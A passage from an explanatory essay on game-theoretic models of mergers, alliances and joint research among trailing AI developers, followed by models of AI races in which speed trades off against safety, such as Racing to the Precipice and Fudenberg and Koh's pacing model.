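At $8 billion per unit, the 5, 3 and 3 units from the first example become budgets of $40 billion, $24 billion and $24 billion. The prize is worth $100 billion. If everyone competes separately, the leader can be sure of winning by spending slightly more than $24 billion. Its expected profit is $76 billion, and each laggard's is zero.

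If the laggards pool their money, they can outspend the leader's $40 billion. In Konrad and Kovenock's model, the allies then fight each other for the prize, each with a new budget of $24 billion, and both spend all of it. They have $12 billion of the prize left, or $6 billion each, after subtracting the $40 billion spent to beat the leader and the $48 billion spent fighting each other. The leader's expected profit drops to zero.

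The merger pays only if the spending limits are of intermediate size. If the laggards had only $19 billion each, their combined $38 billion could not match the leader. If the leader had $60 billion and each laggard $36 billion, the fight against the leader and the fight between the laggards would together cost more than the prize is worth. In the middle range, neither laggard can beat the leader alone, so each has a reason to contribute, and neither has enough money to use up the whole prize fighting the other.

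A merger avoids the internal fight. With the original budgets, the merged company would spend $40 billion to win $100 billion, leaving $30 billion for each side instead of $6 billion. It would also make a profit in the case with larger budgets, where the alliance fails. A merger is profitable as long as the combined budget exceeds the leader's and the leader's budget is less than the prize.

Ehrlich, Harmon and Sanders (2020), in *The alliance formation puzzle in contests with capacity-constraints*, looked for evidence of such limits in American football, where a defence can send one or two players to cover a receiver. Their model predicts that if players' speed had no physical limit, two defenders would succeed less often than one (33% of the time against 50%), because each would leave some of the work to the other. In 8,508 recorded plays, single defenders succeeded 36% of the time and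 pairs 48%.

That is consistent with Konrad and Kovenock, but it is a loose test. The second defender is an extra player, whereas two merging laggards were already competing with the leader. Football players also can't buy more speed, but a company with rich investors may be able to raise its ceiling.

### Minimum scale and overheads

The contest formula gives even the smallest competitor some chance of winning. In AI, there may be a minimum scale below which a developer can't compete at all, for example because it can't afford a large enough training run.

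Suppose the minimum is 4 units. Two separate laggards with 3 units each fall short, so the leader is certain to win. If they merge, their 6 units clear the minimum, and at m = 1 each laggard's share of the prize rises from zero to 27%. Even at m = 0.5, where merging was a mistake in the first example, each share rises to 26%. With a minimum of 2 units, both laggards can already compete separately, so the threshold makes no difference. With a minimum of 7, their combined units fall short and they need a third partner.

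Overheads have a milder effect. If every developer has to spend 1 unit on work that doesn't depend on its size, such as collecting data and building training software, the leader has 4 effective units and the laggards have 2 each. Separately, each laggard has a 25% chance of winning at m = 1. The merged company has this overhead only once, which leaves it with 5 effective units, so each laggard's share rises to 28%. Skaperdas's condition still holds in both examples, because the combined resources carry more weight than they did separately, but the extra weight comes from the fixed overhead, not from the exponent m.

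A threshold can also make it easier for partners to cooperate without merging. *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets* (Konrad and Morath, 2021) models groups that need a certain total contribution to win a prize. Each member has a fixed budget to spend on the group's success or save for the internal fight over the prize, and loses whatever it doesn't use. The groups often succeed anyway, either because all members contribute or because one volunteers the whole amount. If no member can reach the threshold alone, the group can succeed only through joint contributions.

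Compute resembles these budgets in that unused chip time can't be recovered later. But a developer can rent out chips it doesn't use, so it gives up some income by contributing them to a joint project.

### The value of independent attempts

Two trailing developers make two attempts at overtaking the leader, and a merger may leave only one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a decisive advance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A merged company with a single project therefore needs a 19% chance of success to match the two separate attempts.

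A merger replaces two attempts with one, and how much that loses depends on how similar the attempts were. If both laggards follow the same method and always succeed or fail together, the second attempt adds nothing, so the merged company only has to match the 10% chance of success that each had alone. If the correlation between their successes is 0.5, the merged company needs a 14.5% chance.

The loss is larger for laggards that gamble. In the earlier example of risky research, a laggard that gambled beat the leader about 31% of the time. If two such laggards gamble independently, the chance that at least one beats the leader is 52%. To match that, a merged company taking one gamble of the same size would need to raise its average result from 90 to about 101, slightly above the leader's average.

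A merged company can also keep both projects. *Merger and collusion in contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2001) examines this choice for firms that can keep all their products in the competition or cut the number. The better option depends on the shape of the contest success function. With fixed resources, a company at m = 0.5 does best to divide its 6 units between two projects, which keeps the laggards' joint chance at 61% instead of letting it fall to 52%. At m = 2 it should put everything into one. So when m is below 1, a merger need not reduce the laggards' joint chance, but it doesn't raise it above what they would have had as separate companies.

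Two teams within a merged company may not try different things, since they may share managers and opinions about what works. But separate companies often pursue the same idea because it looks the most profitable. In *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, Moraga-González describes a model in which firms divide their research spending among projects, and a merger moves money from the most profitable project to the alternative one. A firm that invests in the popular project gains partly at its rival's expense, and this incentive disappears when the two merge. Two AI laggards that are both copying the leader might therefore explore more widely after a merger.

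### Developers short of compute

A developer that is short of compute can't increase its effort at will. It has to wait for chips, electricity and data centres, and it normally uses everything it has. Over a year or so, a model with fixed resources fits its situation better than one with freely chosen effort. The merged company is then unlikely to make the research cuts that lowered the laggards' joint chance of winning from 40% to 33%.

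The leader may be able to respond to a merger by spending more. Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion, m is 2, and each laggard has a fixed $30 billion of compute, while the leader can buy as much as it wants. Against two separate laggards, the leader's most profitable budget is about $74 billion, which gives the laggards a combined 25% chance of winning. If they merge, the leader raises its budget to about $87 billion, and their chance is 32%. It would have been 40% if the leader had not reacted, so the leader's extra spending cancels about half the gain. At m = 1 the leader would not change its budget, because only the laggards' total spending affects its chance of winning.

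Over several years, trailing developers can order more chips and build more data centres, so the economic models in which companies can adjust their spending become more relevant. Lower unit costs then matter more than the combined size of the two companies. Owners who care only about profit might accept a merger that saves them money even if it makes the leader's position more secure, but a government that wants a national champion to catch up would not.

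The case for merging is strongest when a small advantage in resources greatly raises the chance of winning and the merging laggards together have more resources than the leader, or when neither can reach the minimum scale alone. The case is weaker if other laggards stay out of the merger but share its benefit, if the partners have promising but different research ideas, or if second and third place both bring large enough rewards that giving up one of them is a large loss.

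The companies also have to be able to use their compute together. Chips in distant data centres, or from different manufacturers, may be hard to combine in one training run. With two equal laggards and m = 2, the merger no longer raises their joint chance of winning if it wastes more than 29% of their combined resources. At m = 1.2, the limit is 11%.

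## Alliances whose members stay independent

Allies, unlike merged companies, choose their contributions separately, and if they win they may still have to settle who gets the prize. Esteban and Sákovics (2003), in *Olson vs. Coase*, modelled three players competing for a prize that only one can have, and found that no two of them would both want to ally against the third. Yet companies and countries often form such alliances, which economists call the alliance puzzle.

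Two problems weaken the alliance. Each ally free-rides on its partner's effort, and each values a joint victory less because it expects that they will then use up part of the prize fighting over it.

### A worked example

Suppose three equal developers compete for a prize worth 1, with m equal to 1 and each unit of effort costing 1. If they compete separately, each wins a third of the time and earns 1/9, as in the merger example.

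Now two of them ally. Let A be the allies' combined effort, B the outsider's effort, X the total, and V the value of a joint victory to each ally. One more unit of effort from an ally raises the alliance's chance of winning by B/X², so the allies add effort until V × B/X² = 1. The outsider keeps the whole prize if it wins, so it adds effort until A/X² = 1. These conditions give A = V × B, so the alliance's chance of winning is V/(1 + V).

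If the allies have agreed to split the prize equally and peacefully, V is 1/2 and they win a third of the time. If they competed separately, one or the other would win two thirds of the time. The allies' combined effort is 1/9, and if each contributes half of it, each earns 1/3 × 1/2 − 1/18 = 1/9, the same as without the alliance. But the model does not require equal contributions. If one ally provides all the effort, it earns 1/18 and its partner earns 1/6.

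If the allies have to fight for the prize after winning, they enter a second contest between two equal players. Each spends 1/4 and wins half the time, so V, each ally's expected profit from the second contest, is 1/4. As a result, the alliance wins the first contest only 20% of the time. The allies' combined effort falls to 1/25, and each earns 1/5 × 1/4 − 1/50 = 0.03.

For comparison, the table also includes a merger and an alliance whose members agree on their efforts in advance but still fight over the prize.

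| Arrangement | The two partners' joint chance | Profit of each partner | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 67% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Merger | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Separate efforts, peaceful split | 33% | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Agreed efforts, later fight | 33% | 0.028 | 0.444 |
| Separate efforts, later fight | 20% | 0.030 | 0.640 |

In this example, the later fight does far more damage than free-riding. Allies that agree on their efforts but still fight afterwards win more often than allies that free-ride, but earn slightly less because the outsider responds by spending more. A more decisive fight is also more wasteful. If m is 2 in the second contest, the two allies spend the whole prize fighting over it, so V is zero and neither has any reason to help beat the outsider.

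Esteban and Sákovics obtained their result with a different cost function, in which doubling effort quadruples its cost. When the three players are equally strong, an alliance reduces each ally's payoff from 0.222 to 0.151, even though splitting the work between two partners lowers its total cost. When the players are unequal, sometimes one ally wants the alliance but never both, and the outsider always gains. Even if the two allies partly share each other's goals, they do better without the alliance unless those goals are identical.

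This reverses Skaperdas's finding that two weaker players ally whenever the contest has increasing returns. His players have fixed resources and use all of them, so nobody can free-ride. A developer's total compute may also be fixed for a year, but the developer can still free-ride by keeping compute for its own models instead of giving it to a joint project.

AI developers that win a race together could later fight a price war with each other. Esteban and Sákovics mention two firms that join forces in a patent race and then compete in the product market. Two developers that train a model together can each have a copy, but if they sell it to the same customers, they may compete away much of the profit. If the prize is control over an AI system powerful enough to dominate its rivals, giving each partner a copy might make the fight between them worse.

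### Agreeing on shares in advance

One remedy is a contract that fixes each partner's share of the prize before the contest. An equal split prevents the fight over shares, but partners can still free-ride. Boudreau and Sanders compare an equal split with a rule that divides the prize in proportion to the partners' contributions.

Under the proportional rule, an ally that contributes x expects to receive the alliance's chance of winning, A/X, times the ally's share of the prize, x/A. This equals x/X, the same as its chance of winning alone. The rule eliminates free-riding, but the alliance then has no effect, because the partners contribute as much as they would have spent separately and again earn 1/9 each.

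Proportional shares become useful when cooperation also lowers costs. If the alliance cuts its members' unit cost by 25%, each partner earns 0.14 under an equal split, and the alliance wins 40% of the time. With proportional shares, each partner earns 0.16 and the alliance wins 80% of the time. A merger with the same saving would earn each partner slightly more, 0.163, but would win only 57% of the time, because the merged company has no internal competition to keep its spending up. For a government that mainly wants the leader to lose, the alliance with proportional shares would be the better choice.

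Boudreau and Sanders see a similar pattern in NATO. Until 1966 the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected all members whatever they spent, and larger economies devoted a larger share of their income to defence than smaller ones. From 1967, NATO planned to meet small attacks with conventional forces, so a member's safety depended more on its own spending. The correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence disappeared, but it had returned by the 2010s. This fits the theory, but the threat NATO faced also changed greatly over those decades.

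A proportional rule requires the partners to measure what each contributed. That may be manageable if both supply the same type of chip, but it is much harder if one supplies chips and the other a research idea that halves the number of chips needed. A partner could also inflate its contribution, for example by staffing the project with people who do little.

Partners can try to agree on how to divide the prize after they win, since both would rather bargain than fight. Esteban and Sákovics found that alliances may form if members can divide the prize as a fight would have, without fighting. They showed this mainly for cases where the outsider is much weaker than the two allies combined, which doesn't describe laggards facing a leader.

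### Contributions that complement each other

So far, the alliance's strength has been the sum of its members' efforts. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, replaced the sum with a formula that rewards combining efforts from different members:

E = (e_1^(1−σ) + e_2^(1−σ) + ...)^(1/(1−σ))

Here e_1, e_2 and so on are the members' efforts, E is the strength of the alliance, and σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the efforts complement each other. When σ is 0, E is the sum of the efforts. When σ is 0.5, two equal efforts make the alliance four times as strong as one of them alone would, and when σ is 0.75, 16 times as strong.

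In the three-developer example, suppose the allies' combined effort counts for s times the ordinary sum of their efforts. The alliance's chance of winning is then sV/(1 + sV). If the allies split the prize equally and peacefully, each ally's profit exceeds 1/9 whenever s is above 1. If they have to fight afterwards, s must be above about 5.2 for profits to exceed 1/9. To win as often as they would have separately, the allies need an s of 4 with the peaceful split and 8 with the fight.

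An alliance that benefits its members can still break up if one of them could do better elsewhere. Konishi and Pan studied this with four equal players who can freely join or leave any alliance. If an alliance wins, its members fight each other over the prize. Each player earns 0.063 without alliances and 0.094 in two rival pairs, because two small contests waste less effort than one large one. The next table shows what a member of one pair would earn by changing sides.

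| σ | Stay in the pair | Leave and compete alone | Join the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.021 |
| 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| 0.8 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.097 |

(For a player who leaves at the two higher values of σ, Konishi and Pan print half these amounts, but their own formula gives 0.040 and 0.012. The conclusion is the same.)

At σ = 0.5, a lone player is more effective than a pair whose members free-ride and expect to fight each other, so the pairs break up. At σ = 0.8, a third member adds enough strength to justify facing two opponents in the final fight instead of one. The fourth player then joins too, so all four compete only with each other and again earn 0.063. The two pairs are stable only at σ = 0.75, where a player who leaves is too weak and one who joins a larger alliance faces too many opponents in the final fight.

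More generally, Konishi and Pan proved that two rival alliances can be stable only if σ is strictly between 2/3 and 4/5. If the members of the winning alliance share the prize peacefully, less complementarity is enough. With many players, two equal alliances can then be stable when σ is roughly between 1/2 and 2/3.

The upper limit depends on alliances having to accept anyone who wants to join, but AI developers can refuse a partner. In Konishi and Pan (2019), *Sequential Formation of Alliances in Survival Contests*, alliances form one after another and can exclude outsiders. When complementarity is strong, exactly two alliances of unequal size form, and members of the larger one earn more. A laggard that waits too long to choose partners could end up in the smaller alliance.

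### When distrust increases contributions

Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, reached a different conclusion about conflict between partners. In their model, countries divide their resources between weapons and productive uses, and the prize is whatever the losing side has not spent on weapons. Allies share the prize in proportion to their weapons, but with probability θ the alliance breaks down and every country fights every other.

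The possibility of a breakdown makes the allies arm more, because each may need its weapons against the other. With three equally rich countries and no risk of a breakdown, two allies win 44% of the time. If the risk, θ, is 25%, they put about 27% more into weapons and win half the time. Their payoffs rise only from 0.1235 to 0.125, because the extra weapons use up most of the gain. If θ is above 50%, they are worse off than with no risk.

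When allies are unequal, the weaker one tends to spend a larger share of its resources on weapons. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the allies start with 46% and 29% of all resources. When the risk of a breakdown is 50%, the stronger ally spends 35% of its resources on weapons and the weaker one spends 45%. A small country may therefore prefer an ally of similar size to a much stronger one, even if it trusts the stronger one more.

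In Niou and Zeigler's model, allies can use the same weapons against the outsider and then against each other, so contributing to the alliance also helps each ally defend itself against its partner. This is the main difference from Esteban and Sákovics's model, where effort against the outsider is used up and each ally must make a new effort in the final fight.

If a joint project ends badly, an AI developer that built a data centre for it and kept ownership will be stronger, while one that gave its partner training data or research methods will be weaker, because the partner can keep using them. Distrust might therefore encourage developers to contribute assets they continue to own and discourage them from sharing data or methods.

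### Helping another laggard without a full alliance

A developer can also help a rival of the leader without a joint project. *The Robustness of Enemy-of-My-Enemy-is-My-Friend Alliances* (Rietzke and Roberson, 2010) studies two players who face the same opponent in separate contests and can transfer resources to each other beforehand. A transfer can benefit even the donor, because the opponent shifts resources away from the donor to compete with the strengthened recipient.

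*Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses a version in which each market consists of several contests, and whoever spends the most on a contest wins it. Suppose a leader with a budget of 100 competes in two markets, each worth 100, against a laggard with a budget of 60 in one and a laggard with a budget of 5 in the other. The leader does best to spend about 78 against the larger laggard and 22 against the smaller. In the model, if a laggard has budget x and the leader spends a larger amount L against it, the laggard wins a fraction x/(2L) of its market on average. The larger laggard therefore expects to win 38.7 and the smaller 11.2.

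If the larger laggard gives 5 to the smaller one, the leader shifts some of its budget and spends 70 against the donor and 30 against the recipient. The donor has lost 8% of its budget, but the leader spends almost 10% less against it, so its expected winnings rise to 39.2. The recipient's rise to 16.7.

Shah and Marden also let one player hand over part of its market, as in an agreement not to compete. Giving only money or only markets benefits both players only in some situations, but giving both can benefit them in almost all situations. If the players care only about their total winnings, the best gift of money, the best gift of markets and the best combination all achieve the same result. However, companies that divide up markets are likely to have trouble with competition law.

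Rietzke and Roberson distinguish alliances in which players can commit to repaying a transfer after the contest from those in which the transfer itself has to benefit both sides. They found that with full commitment, players make the same transfers whether the biggest spender is certain to win or only more likely to win.

These models apply only to separate markets and assume that money has no use outside the contests. They might describe one AI company that sells mainly to businesses and another that sells mainly in its home country. In a single race for one prize, a gift also strengthens the recipient against the donor.

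### Joint research and knowledge that leaks

Companies often cooperate on research and then sell competing products. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin gave the standard analysis in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In their model, two firms first do research that lowers their production costs, and then compete by choosing how much to sell. Some of the knowledge leaks, so when one firm's research lowers its own unit cost by 1, it lowers the other's by β, which is between 0 and 1.

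In this model, a firm's profit margin rises by two thirds of any fall in its own cost and drops by one third of any fall in its rival's. Each unit of the rival's research therefore changes the firm's margin by (2β − 1)/3, where β is the share of the knowledge that leaks to the firm. The firm gains from that research if more than half of the knowledge leaks and loses if less than half does.

Suppose each firm starts with a unit cost of 100, the price is 200 minus total sales, and a firm must spend x² on research to lower its own unit cost by x. The table lists how much each firm lowers its own cost when the firms set their research budgets separately and when they set them together.

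| Knowledge that leaks (β) | Separate budgets | Joint budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| Half | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| All | 14.3 | 40.0 |

Firms that set their research budgets together do less research than separate firms when no results leak between them, because much of the benefit of research comes at the partner's expense. They do almost three times as much as separate firms when all results leak, because each considers the benefit to both.

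*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang, 1992) models firms that can choose whether to share knowledge. Firms that shared all their results but set budgets separately made less progress and charged higher prices than firms that did independent research. Progress was greatest and prices were lowest when firms shared results and set budgets together. Two trailing AI developers that agree to exchange research but not to set budgets together could both slow down, since each would wait for the other's results.

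Joint research also avoids duplication. If half of each partner's work repeats the other's and they split the cost of that half, each saves 25%, the saving assumed in the earlier comparison of sharing rules. The advantage shrinks if the results leak to the leader, and partners that build on the same results may lose the benefit of independent attempts.

Savings of this kind may hold many alliances together. Dollinger (2024), in *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, distinguishes an alliance, which raises its members' chance of winning but makes them share the prize, from a technological partnership, which only lowers the cost of their efforts. He finds that no alliance is stable without technological partnerships.

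The models of joint research assume that both partners keep selling products afterwards, so they fit an AI market with room for several suppliers. In a winner-take-all race, better research by a partner also makes that partner more likely to take the whole prize, unless the two have agreed to share it.

### What AI developers could combine

AI developers complement each other when, for example, one has compute and the other has skilled researchers, unusual data or many customers. Suppose a developer's strength is the square root of the product of its compute and its talent. A developer with 9 units of compute and 1 of talent has a strength of 3, and so does one with 1 unit of compute and 9 of talent. Together they have 10 units of each and a strength of 10, which is 1.67 times the sum of their separate strengths. Two developers with 3 units of each would have a combined strength of 6, which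 equals the sum of their separate strengths.

If s is 1.67 in the three-developer example, a peaceful equal split gives each ally 0.165, compared with the 0.111 it would earn alone. If the allies later fight over the prize, each earns only 0.048. Even if one partner had 99 units of compute and 1 of talent, and the other had the reverse, s would be about 5.0, slightly below the 5.2 that an alliance needs when its members fight over the prize. The square root is only one possible formula, but these results suggest that complementary resources are unlikely to make an alliance worthwhile if its members expect to fight over everything they win.

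A developer can also buy much of what it lacks. It can rent compute, license data and hire researchers, and a cloud company with many customers may resell its models for a fee. An alliance is useful only when such purchases are impossible or too expensive, such as when no supplier has enough chips for a large training run or a research team will not leave its employer.

When an alliance ends, the owner of the chips can withdraw them, but a research team can't take back what it has taught its partner. The team may therefore withhold the knowledge its partner most needs until it has been paid or has a firm claim to part of the prize.

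## Models of AI races in which speed raises the risk of disaster

In the models so far, a developer can lose only the money it spent. Many people who work on AI fear that a developer in a hurry will skimp on safety, lose control of a powerful system, and ruin itself, its rivals and everyone else. An alliance of trailing developers could reduce this danger by leaving fewer competitors in the race, which may ease the pressure to hurry. But it could also increase the danger by putting a stronger rival close behind the leader.

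### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

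A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1. The most capable team wins, but its precautions depend on its lead. If it leads the second team by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can win by choosing a level just below 0.5. The second team does this because it prefers an almost 50% chance of success to a certain loss. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, because the second team then couldn't win even with no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety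 level of 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
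| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, the risk rises with the number of teams, and knowing more about capabilities never lowers it. The risk is lower if capability varies more between teams, since skimping on safety is then less likely to change the winner. However, adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks under these conditions and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

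Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce their number. However, their calculation treats a merger as removing one team, with the capabilities of the rest still drawn from the same range. Laggards normally merge to become stronger, and the leader's safety then depends on how the merger changes its lead. In the next table, the leader has a capability of 1.5, two laggards have 0.9 and 0.8, every team knows all three capabilities, and enmity is 1.

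| Capability of the merged laggards | Which team is ahead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | The leader, by 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | The leader, by 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.3 | The leader, by 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.7 | The merged team, by 0.2 | 80% |
| 2.1 | The merged team, by 0.6 | 40% |
| 2.5 | The merged team, by 1.0 | 0% |

Going from three teams to two does not by itself change the risk of disaster in this model, because only the gap between the top two teams matters. A merger raises the risk if it narrows that gap, and lowers it only if the merged team ends up further ahead than the old leader was.

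*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. In the model, when a fixed total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This is another argument for consolidation, which can improve welfare in some conditions. But an alliance of laggards may also attract new investors, which would increase the total. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, and can either raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

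### Racing and pacing

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once, while the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can change their speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper in September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up.

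Each firm's capability, A, grows at a speed that the firm chooses between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. It represents how capable AI can be without danger, given the state of safety research. There is no risk as long as neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits permanently. The hazard is the rate at which this happens: a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within one unit of time. If firm i's rival is firm j, firm i's profit at any moment is

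exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where α is greater than β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate is 3. If both firms start on the threshold and race at full speed, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. If both keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at half that rate, but there is no risk of disaster. Future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the current rate of profit if both pace, and 1/(3 − 1 + hazard) times the current rate if both race. Racing is therefore worth more when the hazard is below 0.5. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth in profits from racing.

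A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profits. The leader gains from slowing down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example. The two cutoffs divide the range of risk into three regions.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Which behaviour can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
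| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

If the hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. With g = 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2.

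In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Meanwhile, a leader on the threshold may slow to the threshold's speed, and a leader above it may stop completely, sometimes after racing a little further. Once both firms are on the threshold, they pace. If the leader is too far above the threshold, however, both firms race forever because waiting for safety research to catch up is not worthwhile.

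In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2 and the follower has 0.1. The hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader keeps racing, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows down, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's future profits are then worth 0.370 times its current rate if both pace, but only 0.340 times if the follower continues to race. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the follower to do the same after catching up.

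The follower benefits even more from pacing. If both firms race at the same top speed, the gap never closes, and the follower's profit stays 26% below the leader's. With pacing, the follower catches up completely, so the leader's restraint removes its own advantage in this equilibrium. Critics of a government-backed slowdown warn that it could instead protect the leading companies.

When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the leader slows down only if the follower is close enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold gains from slowing down if the follower is less than about 0.29 behind. With a hazard of 0.7, the limit is about 0.10. If the follower is further behind, the leader would have to wait too long before both firms were pacing. A closer rival can therefore make the leader more careful, the opposite of what happens in *Racing to the Precipice*.

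### Hidden progress and lost trust

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. A firm can secretly start racing during the delay between building a capability and deploying it, although the capability earns nothing and creates no risk until it is deployed. With the numbers above, pacing can be an equilibrium only if the delay is no longer than about 0.2 units of time at a hazard of 0.7, or about 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any delay, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold however long the delay is.

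Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model can respond to what they learn only by choosing a lower safety level at the start. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace and start racing if it isn't, so each has a reason to keep to the slower pace.

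These results may not carry over to a winner-take-all race. The firms earn profits continuously, so a leader that lets its rival catch up still has a profitable business. If the first to finish took everything, a leader that did this would give its rival an equal chance at the whole prize. The model also has only two firms, and they can't merge, share research or pay each other. With three firms, two might pace while the third raced past them.

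The related model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart. Only advancing creates risk, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. The main example divides profits with a contest success function, as if the firms were continually competing for shares of a prize.

Suppose a firm with capability A has a weight of e^A in that contest, and the hazard is a tenth of the more capable firm's capability. If the rival stops at 0, the leader stops at about 1.6, and the total chance of disaster by then is 12%. If the rival stops at 3, the leader continues to about 3.6, and the chance is 47%. A leader that is far ahead has most of the market, so it gains little from further progress, but one with a close rival can still win many customers. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, an improvement raises profits by the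 same percentage whatever the rival's capability, so a close rival doesn't give the leader this extra reason to continue.

In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on trust, because each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if trust is low, but if it is moderate they may either do that or stop immediately. Detecting a rival's decision sooner can at first make things worse, because each firm is more tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

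### Countries that choose between racing and restraint

Two simpler models treat the competitors as countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, models two equally advanced countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. If either accelerates, both face the added danger.

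Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first, but a country that holds back while the other accelerates has only a 25% chance. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 20. If the danger from acceleration lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 20, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If the loss is more than 20, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would face the same danger either way. With a winner-take-all prize, coming second is worth nothing, and the loss has to be more than 25 before mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

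Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if it brings good returns in the meantime, but the threat of punishing a country for accelerating works only if the other country can detect the acceleration.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a leader and a laggard. Each is a state that either races or pauses. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions and may still win later, though its chance of winning is lower if its rival races. A catastrophe can be worse than total defeat by the rival, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the two are equally bad when enmity is 1.

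Their formulas show how much the gap between the two states matters. Suppose the prize is winner-take-all and a catastrophe is a loss twice as large as the gain from winning. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% of 38%, or about 6%.

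If the laggard catches up, perhaps by forming an alliance, and uncertainty about the technology stays the same, each state now prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both pause and 15% if both race. Catching up therefore makes a safe agreement possible, but it also gives the former leader a reason to race if the two can't agree.

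### Developers that copy one another

The competitors in these models work out their best strategies, while those in evolutionary models copy others that have done well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that race in small groups. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them to save money and work faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. After each race, developers tend to copy strategies that earned more than their own.

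When the final prize is large and close, an unsafe developer that works 1.5 times as fast as its safe rivals always finishes before them. If two developers compete in each race and a setback is more than 33% likely, they earn more on average when everyone is safe. But safe behaviour tends to spread only when a setback is more than 78% likely. Between 33% and 78%, imitation tends to make everyone unsafe, which leaves them worse off than if everyone were safe.

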